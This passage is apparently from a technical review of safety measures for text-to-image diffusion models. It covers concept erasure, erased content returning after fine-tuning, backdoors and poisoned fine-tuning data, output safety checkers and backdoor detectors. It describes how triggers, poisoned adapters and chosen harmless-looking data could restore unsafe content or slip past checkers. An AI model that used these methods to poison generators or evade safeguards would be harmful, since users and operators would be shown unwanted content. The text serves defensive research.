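### Planting a backdoor to test a defence

Braun and colleagues argue that defenders should use these backdoors to test erasure methods. A developer would plant a trigger, apply an erasure method, and check whether the trigger still works. The main advantage is that the developer knows the trigger. Ordinary attacks on erased models have to search for a suitable prompt, so a failed attack may mean only that the search was poor.

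This seems a good use of the method, but a single backdoor isn't enough. AdvUnlearn would pass a test that used only data poisoning for nudity, yet in the celebrity tests the text-encoder backdoor exposed a weakness in it. A developer would need to try several triggers and all four depths. A surviving trigger proves that the erasure method missed a link, but removing every tested trigger doesn't prove that the method would stop an attacker who chose something else.

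Planting a backdoor also changes the model being tested. The deepest attack trains every layer of the denoiser, so its survival doesn't show exactly what the same erasure method would leave behind in a clean model, but other tests can. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared a model's internal activity before and after erasure. They picked out a few dozen features whose response to the concept had weakened, then added the missing activity back while the erased model generated an image, without changing its weights or the prompt.

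Across five erasure methods, this brought nudity back in 48–77% of test pictures, compared with at most 6% with random features. Most art styles and copyrighted characters did not return reliably. The nudity figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the better of two ways of choosing which layers to change for each method. The added activity also comes from the original model, so it may supply some of the missing information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence of how the erased model responds, not as proof that it has kept the whole concept.

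The two tests would complement each other, since one checks for planted links and the other for what erasure leaves in a clean model. Braun's team has released its poisoned models, which should make its test easier for other researchers to run. The backdoors also survived two erasure methods on the newer generator FLUX, though detectors can flag some of them. The stress test is not yet routine. In 2026, Grebe and colleagues, largely the same team, published their own erasure method before testing it against these backdoors, and they listed that testing as an important next step.

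## Erased content that returns after later fine-tuning

An erased concept can come back without an attacker or a backdoor trigger. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the models on other, harmless images, and found that many of the models could generate the erased concepts again, which they call concept resurgence. People who fine-tune a "safe" model on their own pictures could therefore undo the safety work by accident.

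### Harmless images after seven erasure methods

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested ESD, UCE, MACE and four other methods that fine-tune the model's weights: SDD, EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn. In the unsafe-content task, they erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, then fine-tuned each model on a set built from prompts that had produced no flagged pictures in ten tries. In the celebrity task, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten others. The table gives the share of test pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe or recognised as an erased celebrity.

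| Method | Unsafe, before fine-tuning | Unsafe, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7% | 84.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 31.7% | 87.6% | 0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 40.3% | 84.8% | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 84.0% | 87.2% | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| MACE | 27.5% | 31.9% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 64.9% | 67.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD is missing because erasing unsafe content with it left the model unable to draw anything.

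The test prompts for unsafe content had originally produced flagged pictures at least 70% of the time, so rates of 84% and 88% probably mean little of the erasure was left. MACE's small rise is within the margin of error. UCE barely changed, but it had removed little to begin with. UCE's celebrity result is better evidence that it resists fine-tuning, especially because the team retrained all of that model's weights but used only a LoRA adapter for most of the others.

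Very little fine-tuning can be enough. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps brought recognition of them back up to 12%.

Other celebrities are closely related to the erased ones, but the effect doesn't depend on that similarity. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, independently found that erased concepts revive after fine-tuning even with general or unrelated prompts. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a similar result in a small sample from the newer generator FLUX, where 12 of 43 pictures rated safe after a safety edit lost that rating after fine-tuning.

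The unsafe-content task did not include nudity, and it relied on Q16, an older classifier with known weaknesses. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, covered explicit content as well, using NudeNet and LlavaGuard. They checked these classifiers against human labels for 250 images and found that they missed 11% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. The team fine-tuned models from eleven erasure methods on harmless data and scored each method's robustness as

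$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in harmfulness after fine-tuning.

By this formula, a score of 0.5 means no change. AdvUnlearn scored 0.159, which would be a rise of less than two points on the paper's 100-point scale of harmfulness, too small to match the "safety collapse" the paper describes. Many methods scored above 0.5, which would mean fine-tuning made them safer. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking the methods.

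After full fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, RECE and UCE ranked highest and AdvUnlearn was second to last. In the backdoor tests with nudity, by contrast, AdvUnlearn did well and RECE did worst. Most methods did better when fine-tuning trained only a LoRA adapter, though AdvUnlearn did even worse. Fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi lowered most methods' scores.

Fine-tuning also improved FID for all eleven methods, and it did not reduce how well the models followed ordinary prompts for any of them. An owner who checked only image quality would conclude that the update had gone well.

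Some of the increase in unsafe pictures may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from erased content returning. Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar rise when they fine-tuned unedited models on safe images, perhaps because the models had become better at following prompts. Fine-tuning an unedited model on the same images would help separate the two effects.

### Erased objects that nobody asked for

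These rates for unsafe content all come from prompts that tend to produce it. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a problem that matters more for somebody with an innocent request. They call it incidental resurgence, in which an erased concept appears in response to a prompt for something else. In their example, MACE had erased several objects, including automobiles. After fine-tuning on other objects, the model drew an automobile for "a photo of an airplane".

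The team measured how often this happened across more than 2,000 prompts for objects it had not erased. It counted only prompts that had not produced an erased object before fine-tuning.

| Method | Three objects erased | Five objects erased |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 0.45% | 0.77% |
| MACE | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| UCE | 0.37% | 0.03% |
| ESD | 0.02% | 0% |
| EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn | 0% | 0% |

The highest rate is about 15 pictures in 2,000, and its margin of error is larger than the rate. Classifier mistakes could explain some of these cases but probably not all, since such mistakes should also have appeared with EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn.

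After fine-tuning, the EraseDiff and SHS models produced the three erased objects more than 99% of the time when prompted for them directly, but never when the prompt didn't mention them. The UCE model produced them only 3% of the time when prompted directly, but had one of the higher rates of producing them incidentally. Whether a model can draw something again is therefore a poor guide to whether ordinary users will see it. The incidental images might appear because methods that redirect words blur the boundary between neighbouring ones such as "airplane" and "automobile", much as the cat attack spread to trucks, but the team didn't test this explanation.

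Nobody seems to have measured how often erased nudity or violence returns unintentionally after later fine-tuning. A result for cars and ships gives little reason to expect a rate of 0.3% for such content, but that rate would mean 3,000 unwanted pictures a day on a service that makes a million.

### A linear model of resurgence

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser, which estimates the noise by multiplying the noisy image by a single matrix $W$. The noisy image is the clean image multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, plus random noise multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Erasure has set $W$ to zero in the directions that represent the erased concept.

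Fine-tuning on other images produces gradients, which also point in particular directions. If these overlap with the erased directions, training changes the weights that erasure had set to zero. The part of the gradient that lies along the erased directions is at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the overlap, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones.

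How far the weights then move depends on the curvature of the loss. In a steep, narrow valley, a short step reaches the bottom. In a shallow one, the same gradient leads to a much longer step. The curvature along the erased directions is at most $2(\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \alpha_t)$, where $\lambda$ is how much the fine-tuning images vary in those directions. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a minimum size for the best step:

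$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert \ge \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

(The main text of the paper gives twice this value, but the lemma in its appendix leads to the version here.)

In two dimensions, let the erased concept be the horizontal direction, (1, 0), and suppose the fine-tuning gradients all point along (0.2, 0.98), which is almost vertical. The overlap is $\gamma = 0.2^2 = 0.04$. With $\alpha_t = 0.64$, the horizontal part of the gradient is at least $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. The table shows the smallest movement in the erased direction for three values of $\lambda$.

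| Variation in the fine-tuning images, $\lambda$ | $\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \alpha_t$ | Minimum movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The overlap is the same in every row, but the movement is about four times as large in the last row as in the first. A low $\lambda$ means the images hardly vary in the erased direction, perhaps because none of them shows the concept. This may be why images with no obvious connection to a concept can still disturb its erasure.

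However, the analysis doesn't show that images with zero overlap would be safe. Zero overlap makes the minimum movement zero, but the actual movement may be larger. The added noise points in every direction, and an intermediate step in the paper's proof shows that it pushes on the erased weights whatever the images contain.

The bounds also apply to changes in the weights, not in the pictures. If the fine-tuning images never varied in the erased direction, a fully trained linear denoiser would learn to remove everything in that direction as noise. Its weights would change a lot without bringing the concept back.

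The theoretical model doesn't include text, so it can't explain why a request for an airplane produces a car. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models. The theory is best treated as a plausible explanation of why erasure is fragile, and the experiments are much stronger evidence that erasure is fragile.

### Deliberate reactivation

If harmless images can bring back an erased concept, restoring one deliberately should be easy. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this with ten everyday objects and five artistic styles. They fine-tuned models from which these concepts had been erased, using two methods, and measured how often a classifier recognised the objects. Before erasure, the classifier recognised them 74.9% of the time on average.

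| Erasure method | After erasure | After training on example pictures | After reversing the erasure objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure mostly suppresses concepts without removing them. Recovering the objects by training on example pictures is weak evidence for this, because the technique they used is designed to teach models new subjects and might also have taught a model never trained on French horns to draw one. Recovering them by reversing the erasure objective is stronger evidence, because this method, like ESD itself, uses a model's own predictions and no example pictures. The ability to draw the objects therefore probably remained in the ESD model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports something similar in classifiers, whose internal features retain much of the information that was supposedly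 unlearned.

Liu and Zhang did not test nudity. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) did, and found that ESD's erasure of it withstood hostile prompts better than retraining.

In these experiments, people openly retrain a model they control. The results show that erasure can't reliably stop somebody from misusing a downloaded model. They matter less for ordinary users, because the person who restores the concept knows about it and wants it.

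### Poisoned fine-tuning data

In the covert case, someone who supplies part of the fine-tuning data wants to restore a concept that the model's owner wants to keep erased. The supplier might be a contractor, or a customer of a service that fine-tunes models on uploaded pictures.

The supplier could slip in pictures that are themselves unsafe. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which as few as 20 steps of fine-tuning on harmful images largely restored a model's unsafe abilities. But the supplier's images would be mixed with other people's, and an owner who cares about safety would probably screen them with a classifier before fine-tuning.

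Pictures that look harmless would pass such a check. Apparently nobody has tested whether an attacker could use them to secretly restore nudity or violence in an image generator. Alam and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose seemingly harmless data close to the erased concept, but their experiments involve only well-meaning users who know nothing about what was erased.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a language-model experiment in which He and colleagues selected harmless training examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened the model's safety. In another language-model experiment, Halawi and colleagues encoded harmful requests and answers so that each example looked innocuous. Selecting examples by their gradients seems more likely than encoding to carry over to images, because it resembles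 the idea of overlap in the linear model.

Deliberately choosing harmless images to bring back erased content might add very little against a model that relies on ESD, because harmless images that nobody had chosen for that purpose already raised its flagged rate to 84%. Sabotage would also be hard to distinguish from an accident. Careful selection could matter more against UCE or RECE, which held up well under ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by comparing copies of the same erased model fine-tuned on two equally large sets of harmless pictures from one pool, one chosen at random and the other by an attacker.

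A successful attack would restore the model's ability to draw nudity, but it would not necessarily affect innocent requests. A request for a cat would still produce a cat unless the attacker also tied the word "cat" to explicit pictures, as Wu and colleagues did with hateful memes.

### Erasure designed to withstand fine-tuning

*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* presents an early defence that tries to separate harmful images from harmless ones inside the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than existing erasure methods and noticeably damaged the model's other abilities.

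Their own method, ResAlign, simulates fine-tuning while it erases. At each round, it fine-tunes copies of the model on varied data with varied settings, measures how much harmfulness comes back, and adjusts the original weights to reduce this. The objective is

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at producing unsafe images, $R$ penalises damage to its other abilities, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ denotes the model's weights after simulated fine-tuning. The last term measures the harmfulness that fine-tuning restores. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms.

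Li and colleagues argue that this favours weights around which the harmful loss is flat. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small random amount $\xi$, the expected increase in the loss is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\xi^{\top} H\, \xi\right]$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The flatter the loss, the smaller the increase. This doesn't contradict the linear model, in which flatness makes resurgence worse, because that result concerns the fine-tuning loss. A flat fine-tuning loss lets the weights move further, while a flat harmful loss means that a given movement does less harm.

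An attacker's data would not shift the weights at random, so the flatness argument is weak evidence about deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues report that ResAlign stays effective when the fine-tuning data contains some harmful images, and against attacks designed to defeat it. These tests are probably the closest existing ones to the covert case, although their images are openly harmful.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) also prepares a model to resist later fine-tuning, by making it lose related harmless concepts if somebody tries to teach it the erased one again.

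In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) instead add a short hardening step, PGU, after erasure. They record the denoiser's internal activity for concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs if the erased concept is a golf ball, and find the main directions of that activity. They then train for 100 more steps, removing the part of each gradient that lies along those directions.

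The researchers tested PGU on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by fine-tuning erased models in ten stages, starting with pictures close to the erased concept. The table shows the highest rate at which a classifier recognised the concept at any stage. They treat 30% as the threshold for revival.

| Model | Van Gogh's style | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u alone | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u with PGU | 28.6% | 40.0% |
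| ESD-u with Meta-Unlearning | 35.2% | 22.5% |

PGU took about six minutes and Meta-Unlearning about two hours. Aladawi and colleagues describe the protection for Van Gogh's style as complete, which overstates a result just below the threshold. They also say that PGU guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the golf ball still came back, at the fourth stage instead of the first. The mathematics doesn't support a guarantee either, because it limits the gradients only during the 100 hardening steps, and later fine-tuning uses gradients without that limit.

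The experiment tested only one style and one object, so it shows nothing about nudity or violence. PGU also can't fix a failed erasure. UCE had left the golf ball recognisable in 80% of pictures before any fine-tuning, and hardening made no difference.

*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reverses erasure by fine-tuning the model, and an erasure method, DiMUM, that withstands this attack better than earlier methods.

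In other recent work, "robust" means resistant to attacks that don't change the model's weights. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) assumes that even the strongest attacker can inspect the model but can't change its weights. *VisualErase*, from October 2026, trains a model to turn pictures that contain a concept into edited versions without it, both with and without a prompt. It was tested against seven attacks that search for prompts, embeddings or starting noise, and the highest success rate for recovering nudity was 0.1%. None of the attacks involves fine-tuning.

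Such a method might also withstand fine-tuning, since it changes more than the model's response to particular words. But AdvUnlearn's results are a good reason to test this directly. In the same experiments, five prompt attacks that tried to recover Van Gogh's erased style each succeeded against AdvUnlearn 2% of the time or less, yet it was among the worst-performing methods when Alam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary photographs.

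## Do output safety checkers catch what a poisoned generator makes?

Later fine-tuning can undo concept erasure, but it doesn't change an output safety checker, which is a separate program that inspects the finished picture. In principle, the checker should catch an explicit picture whether it came from a backdoor, a mislabelled training pair or a user who asked for it. But a checker only covers the kinds of content its designers thought of, and almost all published tests use pictures from unaltered generators.

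### From a list of concepts to a written policy

Stable Diffusion's original checker uses CLIP's image encoder to turn the finished picture $x$ into an embedding $E(x)$. It compares this with a fixed list of stored concept embeddings $c_i$, each with its own threshold $\tau_i$, and blocks the picture if

$$\cos(E(x),\,c_i) > \tau_i$$

for at least one concept on the list. This takes very little computation, but a picture that resembles nothing on the list will pass, however offensive it is. *InGuard* (2026), which presents a newer safety system from Alibaba, describes the original checker as a filter for sexual content.

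LlavaGuard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are vision-language models that judge a picture against a written policy. The policy that Friedrich and colleagues used with LlavaGuard also covers criminal planning, animal cruelty and disasters. A written policy can make finer distinctions than a list of concepts. An operator can extend it by editing the text, though the model may not apply a new rule reliably. The versions in that study have 4 to 11 billion weights, so they need far more computing power than the original checker.

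### Why the picture is a better guide than the prompt

Even with an unaltered model, a prompt doesn't determine whether a picture will be safe. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten pictures from each of 7,640 prompts about unsafe subjects, changing only the starting noise. About 54% of the pictures were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. A filter that examines only the prompt has to allow all ten pictures or block all ten.

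A poisoned generator is an extreme case of this mismatch, since it produces a harmful picture from a harmless prompt. A checker that examines only the picture requires no information about the trigger or whether an attack has taken place.

Few researchers seem to have tested this argument directly on poisoned generators, but some attack experiments provide indirect evidence. In nine of Lapid and Dubin's twelve ControlNet tests, the classifier used to score the attack flagged at least 90% of the pictures, so blocking everything it flagged would have stopped most of the explicit ones.

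This evidence is partly circular. An explicit picture that the classifier missed would have counted as a failed attack, so the experiment can't show how many the classifier missed. The same problem affects other attack studies that use classifiers to identify successes. People would have to label the pictures to measure how many were missed.

### Hateful memes and offensive text

The case for checkers is much weaker when the unsafe content isn't sexual or violent. Wu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's checker rates the Pepe the Frog meme as safe. They also cite a 2023 study by Qu and colleagues, *Unsafe Diffusion*, whose classifier was over 90% accurate on five categories of unsafe images but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Hateful content was one of the five categories, so a classifier can miss unsafe content even when it has a category for it.

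The 44.19% figure is now mostly of historical interest, since a recent vision-language model may well recognise a famous meme. But the poisoned models in the cat experiment often produced distorted versions of the meme, some with whiskers or ears, and nobody seems to have measured how well current checkers recognise those.

Less familiar symbols are even harder for a checker to catch. A cartoon frog is usually harmless, and whether a particular one is hateful depends on how a group uses it. A checker that blocked every cartoon frog would annoy many users, while one that blocked only exact copies of known memes would miss new variants. Coverage can also be narrow, as with *InGuard*, which detects pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, including SpongeBob, but has no category for hate.

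Offensive text inside a picture raises a similar problem. If a poisoned generator draws an ordinary street with a slur on a shop sign, a checker that compares images with a list of sexual concepts will find no match. A vision-language model has a better chance of catching the slur because it can often read the sign, but none of these studies reports separate results for text. The closest test involved scam links rather than slurs. Poisoned adapters drew the links in the online generators of Civitai and Liblib, but the sites may not have been checking for them.

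Checking whether a picture matches its prompt could help with all of these cases. Wu and colleagues also used BLIP to test whether their pictures showed the animal in the prompt. A service could do the same and flag a "cat" that doesn't look like a cat, without needing a policy on memes. But generators often fail to follow prompts for innocent reasons, so the check would probably be more useful for triggering human review than for blocking pictures automatically.

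### How much checkers disagree

Friedrich and colleagues ran four checkers on the same 10,000 pictures from a model they had trained without any flagged images. Two each flagged 9.2% of the pictures, LlavaGuard flagged 16.6%, and the fourth flagged 19.3%. The researchers attribute the different rates to the checkers' policies, coverage and strictness.

Checkers with similar totals can also flag different pictures. At least one of the other three checkers flagged 14.7% of the training images that LlavaGuard had classified as safe, but in about 93% of those cases only one did. Most of these lone flags probably came from LlamaGuard, which was much stricter than LlavaGuard on the training set. The comparison also exaggerates the disagreement, because LlavaGuard had already removed the most obviously unsafe images.

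These differences matter more because no checker is clearly right, even about nudity, which seems easy to define. *VisualErase*, a paper on an erasure method, reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases in which a stricter judge found no recognisable nudity. Male torsos, blurred pictures, suits of armour and puppets set off false alarms.

The stricter judge combines NudeNet's score with LlavaGuard's answers to two questions. On 83 labelled pictures, it found 15 of the 19 explicit ones and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. The developers chose its thresholds using the same 83 pictures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. But most of NudeNet's 36 detections could be real only if the judge did far worse than that.

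The choice of judge also affects how good the erasure method looks. Its 0.1% maximum for recovered nudity comes from the strict judge. With NudeNet, the same attack that produced the 36 detections succeeds 30.5% of the time, and three older erasure methods resist it better than *VisualErase*. The false alarms explain the high rate, but the ranking still depends on a judge that *VisualErase*'s own developers designed.

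NudeNet's mistakes also matter for the backdoor experiments. When an erased model produces hardly any explicit pictures, false alarms could make up most of the count, so a drop from 18 detections to 2 may mean little. False alarms are much less likely to explain the rise from 52 to 819 that Braun and colleagues found with RECE.

### What happens when poisoned requests are rare

A checker that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the pictures it blocks. Let $\pi$ be the share of pictures that are unsafe because of poisoning, $r$ the share of those that the checker catches (its recall), and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags. If every other picture is harmless, the share of blocked pictures that are really unsafe is

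$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day, and 1,000 of them are unsafe because of a poisoned model. The numbers are invented, but the 44% recall in the last row is close to the old result for hateful memes.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Unsafe pictures caught | Unsafe pictures shown | Harmless pictures blocked | Blocked pictures that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
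| 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 44% | 1% | 440 | 560 | 9,990 | 4.2% |

Moving from the first row to the second catches 50 more unsafe pictures but blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones. A company might accept that if the unsafe pictures were very harmful, but many users would see a blank image instead of a harmless picture. Some would look for a service with a looser checker.

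The low percentages in the last column also make it easy for an operator to miss the attack. In the first row, more than nine out of ten blocked pictures are false alarms, so somebody reviewing a random sample might conclude that the checker is too strict. Grouping the blocked pictures by prompt would make the attack much easier to notice. If the checker blocks 90% of the pictures for one harmless prompt and 1% for most others, something is probably wrong with the model.

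### Stopping a picture while it forms

A normal checker can only examine a finished picture. Since 2025, researchers have developed detectors that can stop generation partway through, mainly to save computing time.

IGD (Yang, Huang and colleagues, *Seeing It Before It Happens*, 2025) classifies the denoiser's noise prediction. The Wukong detector (Liu, Zhang and Long) uses activity near the end of the denoiser. FlowGuard (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the unfinished latent into a rough picture and classifies that.

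CSTI, from *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses classifier-free guidance, which already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt. CSTI subtracts the denoiser's internal activity in one run from that in the other, then applies a linear classifier to a summary of the difference.

| Detector | When it decides | What its training labels describe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
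| IGD | Step 5 of 50 | The prompt | 92% accuracy |
| Wukong | Step 10 of 50 | The picture | 86–95% accuracy |
| FlowGuard | Step 20 of 50 | The picture | 86–91% accuracy on generators used in training, 74–89% on others |
| CSTI | Step 15 of 50 | The prompt | 92–96% recall at a 5% false alarm rate |

The researchers used different prompts and measures, so the results don't show which detector is best. The results do show that a picture's content is partly settled very early in generation. Ordinary checkers can't make much use of this because they weren't built for half-formed pictures. In the FlowGuard tests, one image classifier flagged every half-formed picture as unsafe, and LlavaGuard caught none of the unsafe ones from two of the nine generators.

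For innocent prompts, IGD's training labels matter more than its speed. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 prompts from the I2P collection, labelled unsafe, and 1,400 captions of everyday photos, labelled safe. Each label depended on where the prompt came from, not on the picture it produced, so IGD may have learned partly to tell the two types of prompt apart. Its accuracy fell from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then recovered to 90% at the end. This fits the suspicion, because a detector that relied only on the emerging picture should improve as the picture becomes clearer.

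Li, Wu and colleagues aim to stop risky prompts even when the resulting picture would be harmless. That is a reasonable goal against hostile users, but a poisoned generator produces explicit or disturbing pictures from innocent prompts.

### Would these detectors work on altered weights?

These researchers tested ordinary generators, and apparently none tested a poisoned one. How well their detectors would work on a poisoned generator probably depends on where the attacker made the change.

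IGD might do better than its labels suggest. The deepest backdoor that Braun and colleagues planted trains the denoiser to make the same noise prediction for the trigger as for the hidden concept. IGD classifies that prediction, so it could well flag the trigger as a request for nudity. CSTI uses activity in a middle layer, which the backdoor training doesn't force to match. It also subtracts whatever the runs with and without the prompt have in common, so it might miss unsafe content that an altered model produces in both.

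Wukong relies more heavily on the generator's own weights. It passes words such as "sexual" and "violence" through the key matrix of a cross-attention layer and measures where the unfinished picture matches them. EvilEdit changes these matrices, but mainly for embeddings similar to the trigger's, so the match for "sexual" may hardly change. Concept erasure could cause more trouble, because UCE deliberately changes how the key matrices process words for nudity, which Wukong may need. If an erased model also had a backdoor that brought nudity back, Wukong might be less able to detect it. Retraining Wukong on the erased model might fix this, but nobody seems to have tried.

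FlowGuard's assumptions look the safest. It needs a small decoder for each generator, fitted to that generator's image decoder, which attacks on text encoders, denoisers and adapters don't change. The classifier then checks the small decoder's rough picture, whatever prompt or weights produced it. However, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, two generators it hadn't trained on. The rough picture is also only 128 pixels wide, and FlowGuard blurs it to remove noise, so a slur on a sign would probably be illegible.

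*InGuard* combines checks on the prompt and the picture. It first classifies the prompt's embeddings and adjusts those that seem risky. Partway through denoising, it estimates the finished latent as

$$\hat{x} = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

where $x_t$ is the current latent, $v$ is the direction the denoiser predicts, and $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture. A classifier then checks the estimate.

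If the backdoor is in the text encoder, a triggered prompt gets nearly the same embedding as an explicit one, so the first check could catch it. If the backdoor is in the denoiser, the embeddings look harmless, and only the check on the estimated picture could help. The whole system reached a safety rate of 97.9–98.8% on its developers' own benchmark, but that figure combines all the checks and was measured on unaltered models.

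These detectors also raise false alarms. At the 5% false-alarm rate used to compare CSTI with other detectors, the hypothetical service above would block about 50,000 harmless pictures a day. On harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, CSTI wrongly flagged 5% with one generator and 8% with another, compared with 38% for a text classifier. CSTI's developers had first adapted it with 200 similar examples. IGD wrongly flagged 26% of harmless captions when set to catch 95% of ordinary unsafe prompts.

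### People who run a model without a checker

Every checker and detector described here works only if whoever runs the generator uses it. Friedrich and colleagues point out that users can remove such defences from models with public weights, and they consider changes made during training more durable.

That is a good argument for filtering training data, but filtering doesn't help much against poisoning, because an attacker who alters a checkpoint after its release can undo the original developer's work. A checker would still inspect the images the altered model produces. People who download checkpoints and adapters from strangers could therefore benefit most from a checker, but they can also switch it off. Someone who does so because it keeps blocking harmless pictures also loses protection against a poisoned adapter, probably without making the connection.

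## Tests of methods for detecting backdoors

Backdoor detectors look for the backdoor that causes an unwanted picture, rather than checking the finished picture as output checkers do. They could help when an output checker has no category for the picture, or when somebody wants to know whether a downloaded model is safe to use.

Most recent detectors examine one prompt at a time as the model processes it. The best are more than 95% accurate, but this kind of detector can detect a backdoor only once somebody types the trigger, so a model that has never been flagged may still contain one.

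The studies mostly report two measures. F1 combines precision, $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger, with recall, $R$, the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If half of the test prompts contain a trigger, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 67%, so a lower score is poor. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, and guessing gives 50%. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the threshold the developer sets for raising an alarm.

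### Attention maps that look too similar

Cross-attention produces a map for each word in the prompt, showing how strongly each region of the picture responds to that word. When a model draws a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is normally strongest around the dog. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a trigger makes the other words' maps look like its own, presumably because it has to override those words to produce the attacker's picture.

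The simpler of their two detectors averages each word's map over 50 denoising steps and calculates

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M}\rVert_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of words or word pieces, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for word $i$, and $\bar{M}$ is the average of all the maps. The double bars with the $F$ mean squaring the difference in each region, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A low score means the maps are similar, which is suspicious.

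Suppose a picture has only four regions and each prompt has two words. With invented numbers, the maps might be:

| Prompt | Word | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean | beach | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Triggered | dog | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Triggered | (trigger) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average map is 0.5 everywhere for both prompts. In the clean prompt, each word's map differs from the average by 0.4 in all four regions, so the score is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.4^2} = 0.8$. In the triggered prompt, the differences are only 0.05, so the score is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.05^2} = 0.1$. Any threshold between these two scores would separate the prompts.

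On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this detector had an F1 of 95% against Rickrolling, the attack on the text encoder, and 78% against VillanDiffusion, which hides its backdoor in a LoRA adapter. A third of the prompts it flagged in the VillanDiffusion test were clean. The other detector, a classifier trained on how the maps vary together, did better on VillanDiffusion and had an average F1 of 88.9% over the two attacks.

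T2IShield also tries to find the trigger. It splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, keeps a half that still produces a similar picture, and repeats until one word is left. Wang and colleagues then applied concept erasure to the triggers they had located. Refact, a method that edits the text encoder, cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 1%. UCE cut it only to 20% on average, and three of the 16 triggers still worked every time. Concept erasure can therefore work well against a backdoor, but only if the defender knows the trigger and picks a suitable method.

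### Attention that changes too slowly

Averaging the attention maps over all the steps discards information about how they change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, kept that information and focused on the marker that the text encoder puts at the end of every prompt. This marker carries a summary of the prompt. In clean prompts, its map changes faster than those of the words during the early steps, as attention moves from the summary to the individual words. In triggered prompts, it tends to change more slowly.

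The simpler version of Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) adds up the difference over a few steps:

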